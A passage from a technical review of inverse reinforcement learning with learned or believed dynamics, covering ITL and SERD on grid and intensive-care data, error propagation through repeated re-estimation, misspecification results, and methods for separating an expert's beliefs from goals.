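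With a margin of 10, both versions of ITL choose a near-optimal treatment in every condition, while SERD does so in 68% of conditions and counting in 52%. ITL's perfect score shows that the program met its constraints, but it isn't independent evidence that the model is good, because the same rule provides both the constraints and the right answers. Comparing the predicted next conditions with those of patients left out of the fitting would test the dynamics more directly, at least for treatments that clinicians gave.

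Benac and colleagues chose the margin by fitting ITL with several values and checking its treatment choices on held-out data, for both the original and the transfer task. They settled on 5, which is half the penalty for one level of severity during one step, and report similar results for 10 and 15. With a discount of 0.95, the total value of a condition can range from 200 to 1,200, so the second constraint requires any two commonly used treatments to be almost equally good. The counting estimate breaks 61 constraints at this margin. If some of these involve treatments with thousands of recorded outcomes, ITL overrides good data to make the clinicians' choices look consistent.

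The clinical transfer task is also mild. An appendix describes its new penalty as quadratic, but the printed formula is linear, and its only change is to leave out the oxygen ratio. With a margin of 5, ITL scores 0.97, the Bayesian version 0.90, SERD 0.68 and counting 0.58. The records contain no decisions by clinicians pursuing this second goal, so they can't provide an independent standard for these scores.

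The SERD scores are also unstable. On the transfer task, they are 0.68, 0.16 and 0.31 in the tests with margins of 5, 10 and 15, even though SERD doesn't use the margin. Counting scores 0.58 in all three tests, so the standard doesn't seem to have changed. The differences probably come from where SERD's search happened to stop. This supports the complaint that SERD gets stuck in poor solutions, but it also makes any single comparison with SERD on these data unreliable.

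Benac and colleagues also use the sampled models to predict whether a policy will transfer well. They take two models from the collection, find the best policy for each, and calculate how much value is lost in the first model by following the second model's policy instead of the first's. The average loss over all pairs is the *Bayesian regret*. It is low when the models have the same best policy, or when using one model's best policy in another loses little value. Calculating it doesn't require the real dynamics.

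In the simulated worlds, policies did better on tasks with lower regret. The clinical results are less clear. With a margin of 5, the original task has lower regret than the transfer task (2.49 compared with 2.80) and a higher score. With a margin of 10, the transfer task has lower regret (0.44 compared with 0.55) but also a lower score (0.94 compared with 1). The same is true with a margin of 15. These comparisons are a weak test, because the constraints force the perfect scores on the original task and the two rewards have different ranges. The regret also doesn't reveal an error that all the samples share. If the clinicians wrongly avoid a useful treatment, every permitted model makes it look bad, and the same wrong decision can look best in all of them.

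All these results depend on knowing the reward. The 2024 text left learning rewards and dynamics together to future work, and the 2026 version includes an appendix with learned rewards. Learned rewards make the margin harder to interpret, because doubling or halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so optimal choices can't determine the rewards' scale. In the earlier example where a margin of 0.9 limits the success rate of an untried $b$ to 70%, halving the rewards lowers the limit to 60%, even though the expert's choices are the same.

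## How repeated re-estimation spreads errors, and how to catch them

SERD and ITL both work in rounds, and each round uses values calculated from the previous round's model. Recorded outcomes keep the model close to the truth in states the expert visited often, but nothing corrects it in states the expert never entered, so a guess from one round can constrain the model in the next.

### How a guess becomes a limit

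Take an action $a$ worth 7.2 and a margin of 0.9, so that the untried action $b$ can be worth at most 6.3. Suppose $b$ leads with probability $q$ to a state $u$ that the expert never visited, and otherwise to a dead end worth 0. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate rewards, $b$ is worth $0.9\,q\,V(u)$, so the expert's choice implies

$$q\,V(u) \le 7.$$

The choice limits only this product. To limit $q$ itself, the learner needs a value for $u$, where it has no recordings. Suppose an untried action $c$ in $u$ may lead to the goal, which is worth 10. ITL's loss is zero for any prediction about $c$, so the solver may return a model in which $c$ always reaches the goal. Planning in this model selects $c$ and gives $u$ a value of 9, so $q$ can be at most 0.78 in the next round. But if $c$ really reaches the goal half the time and no other action in $u$ is better, $u$ is worth only 4.5. The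 product then stays below 7 even if $b$ always leads to $u$, so $q$ could be 1.

In SERD, the guess affects the estimate of $q$ through the gradient. At $q = 0.5$, each recorded choice of $a$ pushes $q$ down nearly 15 times as hard when the learner values $u$ at 9 as when it values $u$ at 4.5. If the learner later corrects its value for $u$, the push weakens but doesn't reverse, because a lower $q$ always makes the choice of $a$ more probable. The earlier steps therefore stay in the estimate.

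Overvaluing $u$ does more harm than undervaluing it, because a value that is too high can make the limit on $q$ exclude the truth, while one that is too low only loosens the limit and wastes information. Planning also makes overvaluation more likely, because it picks the action with the most favourable guess. Suppose $u$ has four untried actions that each reach the goal half the time, and the learner's guesses of that probability are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The guesses are right on average, but the highest of the four averages 0.8, which raises the estimated value of $u$ to about 7.2 when its true value is 4.5.

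The constraint also makes the error hard to notice. It keeps $b$ below $a$, so the state where the expert chose between them still has the correct value of 7.2. The error about $c$ has moved into $q$, where the original task doesn't expose it.

### Limits that outlast their reasons

Suppose in a later round the solver returns a success rate of one half for $c$. The value of $u$ falls to 4.5, and the new constraint allows any $q$. But ITL keeps the constraints from all earlier rounds, so $q$ still can't exceed 0.78, even though the guess that produced that limit has been replaced.

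A new task can expose the mistake. Suppose $u$ becomes a goal worth 10, while $a$ is still worth 7.2. If $b$ always leads to $u$, then $b$ is now worth 9 and is the better action. But the old limit caps the value of $b$ at 7.0, so the planner chooses $a$. Because $a$ is better in every model within the limit, the learner also looks certain.

Without the limit, the learner still can't tell whether $b$ works, but the disagreement shows that the demonstrations don't settle the question. If all values of $q$ are equally likely, $b$ is the better action in only one model out of five, and most plans would still choose $a$.

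The Bayesian version of ITL does not inherit the limit in this way. In Benac and colleagues' algorithm, the sampler plans in each candidate model and checks the constraints against that model's own values. It therefore limits the product of $q$ and $V(u)$, so it can accept a model with a high $q$ if $V(u)$ is low. The sampler still starts from the ITL estimate, so it has to move far enough from that estimate to find such models.

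### From transition errors to value errors

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much a wrong transition model can distort values. Let $P$ be the matrix of real transition probabilities under a fixed policy, $\hat P$ the model's version and $R$ the known rewards. The real and predicted values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P V$ and $\hat V = R + \gamma \hat P \hat V$. Subtracting one from the other gives

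$$V - \hat V = \gamma (P - \hat P)\,V + \gamma \hat P\,(V - \hat V).$$

The first term on the right is the error from the next step, and the other passes back value errors from later states.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.95, so values lie between 0 and 20. Suppose also that the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most 0.1 for every state and action. This is the error from moving 5% of the probability from one next state to another. Subtracting 10 from every value leaves the first term unchanged, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The shifted values lie between −10 and 10, so the first term is at most 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95. If $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state, then $\Delta \le 0.95 + 0.95\,\Delta$, so $\Delta$ is at most 19. For a total error of $\epsilon_T$, the general bound is

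$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A small error in every transition could distort a value by 19 out of a possible 20. An error of 0.1 in every reward would add at most 2, because reward errors accumulate over time but don't change which states the model predicts.

The bound of 19 is too pessimistic even for the worst environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace another 5% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than 100%. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least 95% of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps it is at least $0.95^t$. This gives

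$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

which is about 9.7 with these numbers. An environment can reach this bound. Suppose a patient in the stable condition earns 1 per hour and always stays stable, but the model predicts a 5% chance each hour of a permanent decline to a condition worth 0. The real value is 20, and the predicted value is 10.3.

For this to happen, every error must move probability from the best future to the worst, and no later transition may undo the damage. Errors usually do less harm. For example, if a traveller sometimes slips left and the model instead predicts the same chance of slipping right, the transition error can be large, but the value is still correct if both cells are equally far from the goal.

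The lemma's condition is also hard to meet with partial demonstrations, because the error must be small for every pair, including those nobody tried. ITL's models of the five-by-five grid seem to have an average error of about 1.4 per pair. For an error that large, the original bound would be 266, on a quantity that can't exceed 20. Yet those models lead to good choices in about two thirds of the states. The lemma therefore gives no useful guarantee for such a model, but that doesn't mean the model's decisions are bad.

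*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that doesn't need a uniform limit. This version splits the value error into the model's error on the data and the difference between the new policy and the policy that produced the data. More recordings can reduce the model's error on the data, but the policy difference remains whenever a plan uses actions that the expert avoided.

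### Three ways the loop can fail

SERD's search can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a model that no small change improves. Each of ITL's quadratic programmes avoids this, but each depends on values from earlier rounds, so the whole procedure may still give different results from different starting points.

A *self-consistent wrong model* has some wrong transitions, but its values follow from its transitions, its policy is the best one for those values, and the expert's choices look sensible under it. Such a model can be the best fit available. In the earlier example, one model could have $q$ equal to 0.5 and $u$ worth 9, while another has $q$ equal to 1 and $u$ worth 4.5. Both make $b$ worth 4.05, so they explain the choice of $a$ equally well under the hard and the soft reading, and more recordings of the expert choosing $a$ would not distinguish them, no matter how many were added.

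The loop may also fail to converge. Suppose a learner gives $b$ and $c$ one shared success rate $q$ because they are the same kind of move. Suppose also that the expert made such moves a few times elsewhere, always successfully. The recorded outcomes then favour $q = 1$. This makes $u$ worth 9, so the next round limits $q$ to 0.78. At that rate $u$ is worth only 7, so the limit and the estimate both rise to 1. A learner that discards old constraints and waits for its estimates to settle will alternate between 0.78 and 1 forever, without reaching the permitted value closest to 1, which is about 0.88.

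ITL's stopping test prevents this cycle because ITL would stop at 0.78, where the expert's choice looks right. Its answer is stable but further from the recorded outcomes than necessary. In larger problems nobody can work out the sequence by hand, and Benac and colleagues leave deeper theoretical analysis to future work.

Estimates can even grow without limit when a learner computes values from a formula instead of storing them in a table. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, cite a warning that methods which repeatedly fit values to their own predictions can diverge even with infinite data and perfect optimisation. Suppose a learner estimates the values of two states as $w$ and $2w$, and can adjust only $w$. Both states lead to the second state and there are no rewards, so the correct answer is $w = 0$. If the learner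 gives both states equal weight and fits them to 0.9 times the current value of the next state, each round multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and the error grows about tenfold in 30 rounds.

The equal weights cause the instability, because the real process spends nearly all its time in the second state. With all the weight on that state, $w$ would shrink by 10% a round. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists this instability, usually called the *deadly triad*, among the limits of the classical methods. Its three ingredients are a shared formula for many states, values fitted to other estimated values, and data from a different policy. SERD and ITL avoid it in small problems by calculating values exactly from a table.

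### Why a better fit is not enough

None of these failures reliably shows up as a poor fit to the data. A local optimum can fit well even when a better model exists. The two models that make $b$ worth 4.05 fit equally well. In the alternating loop, the estimate of 1 matches the recorded outcomes perfectly, but it is the one that makes the expert's choice look wrong.

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out that a planner can learn to use a single wrong transition repeatedly, even if the model is 99% accurate on average. Matching only the best achievable value isn't enough either, because a model can get the best action right and assign arbitrary values to the others. If the environment then changes and one of those other actions becomes best, the model gives no useful guidance.

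### From wrong dynamics to wrong rewards

If the learner also infers the reward, an error in the dynamics can change what the expert appears to want. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the assumed dynamics are wrong at all, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one. This holds whether the learner models the expert as perfectly optimal or uses either of two standard soft models. They expected nearly correct dynamics to give a reward with similar best policies, but left that case open.

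A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) also found, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that a small error in the dynamics or the discount does not guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. However small the error is, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, at which they describe the two rewards as nearly orthogonal.

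For example, suppose an action leads to state $x$ or state $y$ with equal probability, and its true reward is 1 in both cases. The learner wrongly assumes that $x$ has probability 0.51. A reward of 99 for reaching $x$ and −101 for reaching $y$ then has an expected value of 1 under the learner's dynamics, so it explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. Under the real dynamics its expected value is −1, so an agent pursuing this reward could avoid an action that the expert likes.

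Only an extreme reward can turn a 1% error into a reversal. If the learner knew that every reward was between -10 and 10, the same error could shift the expected reward by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the set still includes the true reward. SERD's forest experiment had only two reward weights, so few rewards like the one in the example were possible.

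Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a more hopeful result with a restricted set of rewards. They also constructed cases in which a tiny error in the model of the expert causes a huge error in the reward. But they showed that the expected squared error in the reward parameters grows at most linearly with the error in the expert's assumed dynamics, if the true reward is unique and the policies satisfy a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that raising a reward parameter can't make an action less attractive and then more attractive again. The condition fails in a simple navigation task they give, so a learner can't assume it holds.

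In their grid experiments, the simulated expert underestimated how often moves go in the wrong direction, and the learner had to infer one number, the reward at the goal. In a lunar-landing game, the learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. The inferred number became more accurate as the model of the expert improved, including in tests that used a policy trained on the play of ten people. These results support the claim that small errors often have small effects when the learner has one number to infer. They provide little evidence about a learner that can assign a separate reward to every transition, which is the setting of the negative theorem.

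More demonstrations can't make up for a wrong model of the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who doesn't follow the true reward exactly, but whose behaviour a nearby reward would explain. With enough data the learner finds the nearby reward, but more data won't close the gap between that reward and the true one. A better model of the expert can help. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large reward errors, which shrank as the models improved.

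When the learner fits the reward and the dynamics together, the inferred reward affects the values, which affect the next estimate of the dynamics. Benac and colleagues tested a version of ITL that does this on 20 sets of grid recordings. It chose near-optimal actions in 73% of states, the same share as with the true reward, and its transition errors were almost the same. But its starting guess for the reward was 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, which is close to the truth except at the barrier. The test therefore shows that the feedback can be harmless when the learner already knows the goal, but it doesn't show what happens when the goal is unknown.

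### Checks that look beyond the fit

Running the whole procedure from several starting points, as Herman suggests for SERD, can reveal a local optimum. If one run fits better than the rest, the others stopped at worse models. If all the runs fit equally well but disagree about $b$, the data don't determine what $b$ does. The starting guesses need to differ on the uncovered pairs, because runs that all assume $c$ always works will produce the same false limit on $q$. A few runs may not be enough. If one start in ten leads to the best model, a learner needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of finding it.

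The learner can check for outdated limits by solving ITL's final programme again with only the constraints that follow from the final values. In the first example, the limit on $q$ disappears. In the example with a shared success rate, $q$ jumps from 0.78 back to 1 and the expert's choice looks wrong again, so dropping the constraint isn't enough. Moving only halfway to each new estimate works better here. The estimate goes from 1 to 0.889 and then to 0.882, the highest rate that the expert's choice allows. Half-steps aren't guaranteed to converge in larger problems.

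Testing on held-out data is useful only if the learner holds out whole states. In the intensive-care data, randomly held-out visits would come almost entirely from conditions that also appear in the training data. A harder test is to remove every visit to a few conditions, refit the model, and compare its predictions for those conditions with what the clinicians did and what happened next. Even this test is easier than the real problem, because the expert visited the held-out states, and states that the expert avoids may behave differently.

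Holding out actions needs more care, because if the learner hides all records of a treatment that the expert used, ITL will treat it as rejected by the expert, and the test will measure the effect of a false constraint. The learner has to mark the hidden treatment as unknown so its absence imposes no constraint.

A self-consistent wrong model can pass all these tests, so the learner should also use the task it plans to do next to compare models that fit equally well. The models with $q = 0.5$ and $q = 1$ agree about $b$ under the original reward. If $u$ becomes a goal worth 10, they give $b$ values of 4.5 and 9, which lead to different actions. The learner then knows, before acting, that observing where $b$ leads would help most.

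Dann and colleagues use a more systematic version of this comparison. They search for the policy whose real and predicted values differ most, collect data where that policy exposes errors, and refit the model. In simulated control tasks, this cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most for planning. A hospital can't try such a policy on patients, but a learner can search for the policy whose predicted values differ most between two fitted models, without acting in the real environment. This search finds only errors on which the models disagree.

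### Learning rewards without a transition model

Another option is to avoid estimating transitions at all. A method that Kang and colleagues first presented in 2025 learns the action values directly from the recordings. It uses the soft model of the expert, in which the ratio of two actions' choice probabilities determines the difference between their values. At a temperature of 1, if the expert chooses one action three times as often as another, the first action's value is higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

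These differences don't fix the overall level of the values. The method therefore assumes that in every state the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, is known. The value of this action must equal its known reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The learner searches for action values that predict the expert's choices and satisfy this equation, using the recorded next states in place of a transition model. It can then calculate the rewards of the other actions.

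Recorded next states introduce a bias that the method has to correct. Suppose an action leads equally often to states worth 10 and 0, and the discount is 0.9. With no immediate reward, the action's correct value is 4.5, but each recorded outcome gives an estimate of 9 or 0, so the squared error is 20.25 every time even though the value is right. A learner that simply minimised this error would distort the values to make outcomes look less variable. Kang and colleagues estimate the part of the error that comes from chance and subtract it.

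They prove that their algorithm converges to the correct action values, apart from an error that shrinks as the data grow. Their objective satisfies the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition*, which means the slope can be zero only at the lowest point, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. The method matched or outperformed existing ones on a standard problem about when to replace a bus engine, including a version with very many states.

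In exchange, the method can't answer the questions about drug B. It assumes that the expert takes every action with positive probability in every state it visits, so enough data will include every action in those states. It doesn't cover states the expert never reaches, where Kang and colleagues consider the problem ill-posed. It also needs the anchor rewards. If an anchor reward is wrong, the estimated reward still explains the expert's behaviour in the original environment, but it may not be the true one.

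If only the goal changes, the learner can attach new rewards to the recorded transitions and search for a better policy without a transition model. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the learner does have to estimate the transitions if the dynamics change, for example because a hospital introduces a drug that alters how patients respond to other drugs.

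## Separating the expert's beliefs from the expert's goals and from reality

ITL and the method of Kang and colleagues assume the expert is right about the dynamics, as SERD did in the forest experiment. If the expert may be wrong, one choice can have several explanations that call for different actions.

Suppose a driver often comes to a fork where one road leads to a harbour and the other to a market, and picks the harbour nine times in ten. The driver may simply like the harbour more. Or the driver may prefer the market but wrongly think that the road there is usually blocked. Under the soft policy at a temperature of 1, a nine-to-one ratio means that the harbour road is worth about 2.2 more to the driver than the market road. If the harbour is worth 5, a blocked road is worth 0 and we ignore discounting, then

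$$b \times m = 2.8,$$

where $m$ is the value of the market and $b$ is the probability that the driver gives to the road being open. More recorded choices pin down the product more exactly, but they never separate $b$ from $m$. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Driver's estimate that the road is open | Real chance that it is open | Value of the market | Better destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
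| The driver prefers the harbour | 100% | 100% | 2.8 | Harbour |
| The driver is wrong about the road | 28% | 100% | 10 | Market |
| The driver is right about the road | 28% | 28% | 10 | Harbour |

If the driver's occasional trips to the market always succeed, the learner can rule out the last row. If the driver never takes that road, all three rows remain possible. A learner that is told the road is open, and assumes the driver knows this, will choose the first row. A learner that is told the market is worth 10, but nothing about the road, will choose the last. Both ignore the row in which the driver is mistaken.

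Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, give everyday examples of this problem. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes the person has full knowledge will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may have a false belief about it, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. The learner can also be mistaken about the person's options. If it treats an unavailable action as available, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid that action.

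Predicting behaviour accurately is a poor test of such inferences. In another of their examples, a person does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal can easily predict fewer days correctly if it gets a few details of the plan wrong.

### The argument that behaviour can't settle it

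Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can separate a person's goals from the person's mistakes. They assume the learner is given the environment and the person's full policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. They then describe the person as a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The learner has to find the person's actual planner and reward among the pairs that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

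If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, every reward is consistent with the expert's policy $\pi$, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

Choosing the wrong reward can also lead to a large loss. Whatever policy the learner follows, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. Under any given reward, the learner's loss is the gap between its score and the best possible score. If the reward's sign is flipped, the loss becomes the gap between the original score and the worst possible score. These two losses add up to the gap between the best and worst scores, which is the largest possible loss, so at least one of them is at least half of it.

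The usual solution to such a problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to produce it, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs are only slightly longer. In one, the driver wants nothing and follows the policy by reflex. In another, the driver gets a point for doing whatever the policy prescribes and cares only about the next point. In a third, the driver loses a point for each prescribed action and tries to lose as many as possible.

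The argument also works only if the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture is true. A sensible explanation of a person's behavior has to include how strong each bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay for chocolate or for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as rational, so the policy alone can't determine these details.

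This conjecture is the least certain step, but much of the conclusion holds without it. Reversing both the planner and the reward of the sensible pair gives the same behaviour and takes only a few extra symbols. A preference for simplicity therefore isn't enough to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite, at least in any programming language where such a reversal is easy to write.

The problem remains even if the learner assumes that the expert plans perfectly and can be wrong only about the dynamics. Any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere can explain the expert's behaviour. The behaviour is optimal under that reward if the expert believes that the action it takes in each state always leads to the state with the highest reward, and that every other action leads to the state with the lowest.

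Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last day. A learner that assumes she is rational apart from random errors is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the paper. A learner that also allows for procrastination, modeled as giving too much weight to immediate costs, never becomes confident of this, but procrastination has to be built into its model beforehand.

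### Using known goals to find beliefs

The driver's case becomes easy if the learner knows that the market is worth 10, because $b$ must then be 0.28. Reddy and colleagues likewise start with known rewards. They observe a person doing tasks whose rewards are known and estimate the dynamics the person believes in. They then use those beliefs to work out what the person wants in tasks with unknown rewards. They assume that the real dynamics are known or that the learner estimates them separately.

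Their method fits a set of soft action values $Q_i$ for each training task $i$, and one model of the believed dynamics $T_B$ that all the tasks share. The action values alone could explain the choices perfectly without revealing anything about beliefs. Reddy and colleagues therefore measure how far each value is from the one that the believed dynamics imply:

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T_B(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

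The program then minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

where the first sum covers the recorded choices and the second covers all states and actions. The number $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the fork, a value of 2.8 for the market road fits the choices best. If the current model says that the driver gives the road a 50% chance of being open, that road should be worth 5, and the squared difference is 4.84. The program can remove this penalty without making the choices less probable by lowering the 50% to 28%.

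This formula omits the recorded next states because they show what happened rather than what the person expected. The penalty also means that, unlike SERD, the program doesn't have to solve a complete planning problem for every candidate model. In continuous environments, where the second sum would have infinitely many terms, Reddy and colleagues calculate the penalty only at a random sample of states and actions.

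### Why one task is not enough

The believed dynamics inferred from a single training task can describe that task's reward and almost nothing about the person's beliefs. If the task is to reach a target, a model in which every action leads straight to the target makes all behaviour optimal, so no choice can contradict it. Under the soft reading, a model in which only the recorded action leads to the target fits even better, because it makes the recorded choices more probable.

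An expert's actions are harder to explain with a wrong model of their beliefs when the expert performs several tasks. Suppose a person on a grid thinks the "left" button moves them right, so they press it for every target on the right-hand side. A model in which the button jumps to one of those targets explains the press when that target is the goal, but makes it look like a poor choice when the goal is another target nearby. A model in which the button moves one cell to the right makes the press a reasonable choice for all of them. With four buttons and four targets, a model could still give each target its own button. The person must use one button for different goals only when there are more tasks than actions.

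Reddy and colleagues tested this in a seven-by-seven grid where any of the 49 cells could be the target. Their simulated users had mixed-up beliefs about what each button did. The estimates of those beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks.

They also tried keeping the believed dynamics close to reality by letting the person be wrong about which real move an action produces, but not believe in moves that are impossible in that state. The person might believe that pressing "left" leads to the next cell on the right, but never to the far side of the grid. This helped when the buttons were scrambled the same way everywhere, but the effect was mixed when the scrambling varied from cell to cell. Wei and colleagues' weight on the recorded outcomes, described in an earlier section, serves a similar purpose. Both methods depend on the expert being roughly right.

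In another simulation, the user had to steer a moving point to a target but believed the point had no inertia, so the user kept overshooting. The method recovered this false belief from 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets. This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. However, the simulated user planned almost perfectly under its false beliefs, which people may not do.

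### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

The human test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three thrusters to land between two flags. Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 people and let them practise for 9 to 18 rounds. Each person then played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. The landing site could be in any of nine places, which gave nine training tasks.

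The game's physics depends on seven settings, such as engine power and game speed. The learner compared 100 random combinations of these settings to find the ones under which the players' choices made most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings, and the best fit was a game slower than the real one. This matches how people played, since they seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed into the ground.

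The program then used the estimated beliefs to help the player. When the player pressed a key, it predicted where the player expected the lander to go and fired whichever thrusters would come closest to that result under the real physics. It didn't need information about where the player wanted to land.

With help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 109.6 and 126.3, both p < 0.0001). These figures imply that the average improvement was about three times its standard deviation across players, so the benefit was both large and consistent. Agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The lander moved 30% more slowly on average, and players switched between actions more quickly, making 84 a minute instead of 18.

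The study shows that the estimated model is useful, but it is weaker evidence of what the players believed. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower than it is. A slower lander may also be easier for anyone to land, whatever they believe. Comparing this help with a program that simply slowed the lander down would have separated these explanations, but the study tested only the two conditions.

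Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the learner could infer the rewards too, this time with simulated users on the grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the user knows the real dynamics, failed to recover the rewards. It succeeded when it instead used beliefs that the learner had already estimated from tasks with known rewards. A variant of SERD that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect the result to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They add that their own algorithm can in principle run with unknown rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

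### Monkeys and a cursor

Golub's experiments with monkeys provide more direct evidence that skilled performers act on wrong models. The experimenters knew the goal and the real dynamics. They also recorded the neural activity that served as the command, which is much more detailed than a choice among six actions.

Golub and colleagues traced about 65% of the errors to the monkeys' mistaken model. Much of the activity that sent the cursor the wrong way would have sent it towards the target if that model had been right. The mistaken model also helped explain why users of such interfaces have long had trouble controlling the cursor's speed. If the researchers had ignored the monkeys' beliefs, they would have had to treat these errors as noise or poor planning.

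The estimation method uses the short delay before the monkey sees the cursor move. During that delay, the monkey has to work out where the cursor is from the commands it has already given, so its next correction shows what it thinks those commands did. Reddy and colleagues point out that the method depends on this delay and also requires linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. These assumptions suit moving a cursor to a target better than controlling a spacecraft that can crash.

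### Beliefs from choices that change over time

Economists have the same problem when they study decisions about work, education or saving. They usually solve it by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about the future match, on average, what happens. As Charles Manski pointed out in 1993, observed choices can fit many combinations of beliefs and preferences. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, working paper 2018, journal article 2021) shows how to estimate both without assuming that the beliefs are correct.

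Their main idea is to watch how choices change as a deadline approaches. For two actions $a$ and $b$, the soft model of choice gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_t(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(b \mid s)} = R(s,a) - R(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T_B(s' \mid s,a) - T_B(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, V_{t+1}(s').$$

The rewards and beliefs stay the same from year to year, but the value of the future changes as fewer years remain. So if a person's choices change while the state is the same, the rewards can't be the reason.

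For example, suppose a household's income is either low or high, and each year a woman decides whether to work. In her last year before retirement, her choice has no effect on later years, so it depends only on the rewards. Suppose that in that year, women work 50% of the time if their income is low and 95% if it is high. If staying at home has the same reward at either income, a high income is worth 2.3 more than a low one in that year. A year earlier, women with a low income work 60% of the time. The increase from 50% to 60% must come from how they expect working to affect next year's income. With a discount of 0.9, they must believe that working raises the chance of a high income by about 20 percentage points. The researcher can compare this belief with what happened to women who did work.

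The answer depends on the assumed value of staying at home. If staying at home is worth 1 more at a high income than at a low one, the same choices imply a belief of 14 points instead of 20. With longer records, An and colleagues can avoid this assumption and do without the final year. They compare how choices change over several years, which cancels the constant rewards and leaves equations for the beliefs.

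Even then, the researcher must know what people believe about one action in one state, for example because that belief is accurate. An and colleagues cite a survey in which people's estimates of their own survival matched the official statistics at age 68. The method also requires twice as many consecutive periods as there are states. That means six periods for three income groups, but it would mean 72 for the 36 patient conditions in the intensive-care study. If the researcher knows people's beliefs about one action in every state, one more period than the number of states is enough.

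When there is no deadline, choices in a given state don't change over time, so the method needs another source of variation. An and colleagues use a second variable whose behaviour people understand correctly, such as a measure of the wider economy. This variable must affect the reward linearly, and people must think it moves independently of the variable they may be wrong about. Changes in the second variable then provide the variation that time provides when there is a deadline.

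An and colleagues applied their method to a long-running survey of American families. They found that women with low household incomes overestimated the chance that their income would rise, while those with high incomes overestimated the chance that it would fall. With correct beliefs, women with low and medium incomes would work more, and those with high incomes would work less. These conclusions assume that beliefs stay constant. If women learn as they get older, the method may attribute the resulting changes in behaviour to the approaching deadline.

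Researchers can also separate beliefs from goals by asking people what they believe. *Correlated Beliefs* (Choukhmane and Earnest, 2026) uses survey data on ten subjects, including inflation, interest rates and survival. Three factors account for 53% of the variation in people's answers, so someone's belief about one subject helps predict their beliefs about others. In the paper's model of household decisions, these connections usually weaken the effect of any single belief on behaviour. A researcher who asks about only one belief may therefore misjudge its effect. In the example at the fork, asking the driver whether the road is open would resolve the ambiguity if the driver answered honestly. But surveys of beliefs are rare, as An and colleagues note, and researchers can't go back and survey the people in historical records.

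### Using known dynamics to find goals

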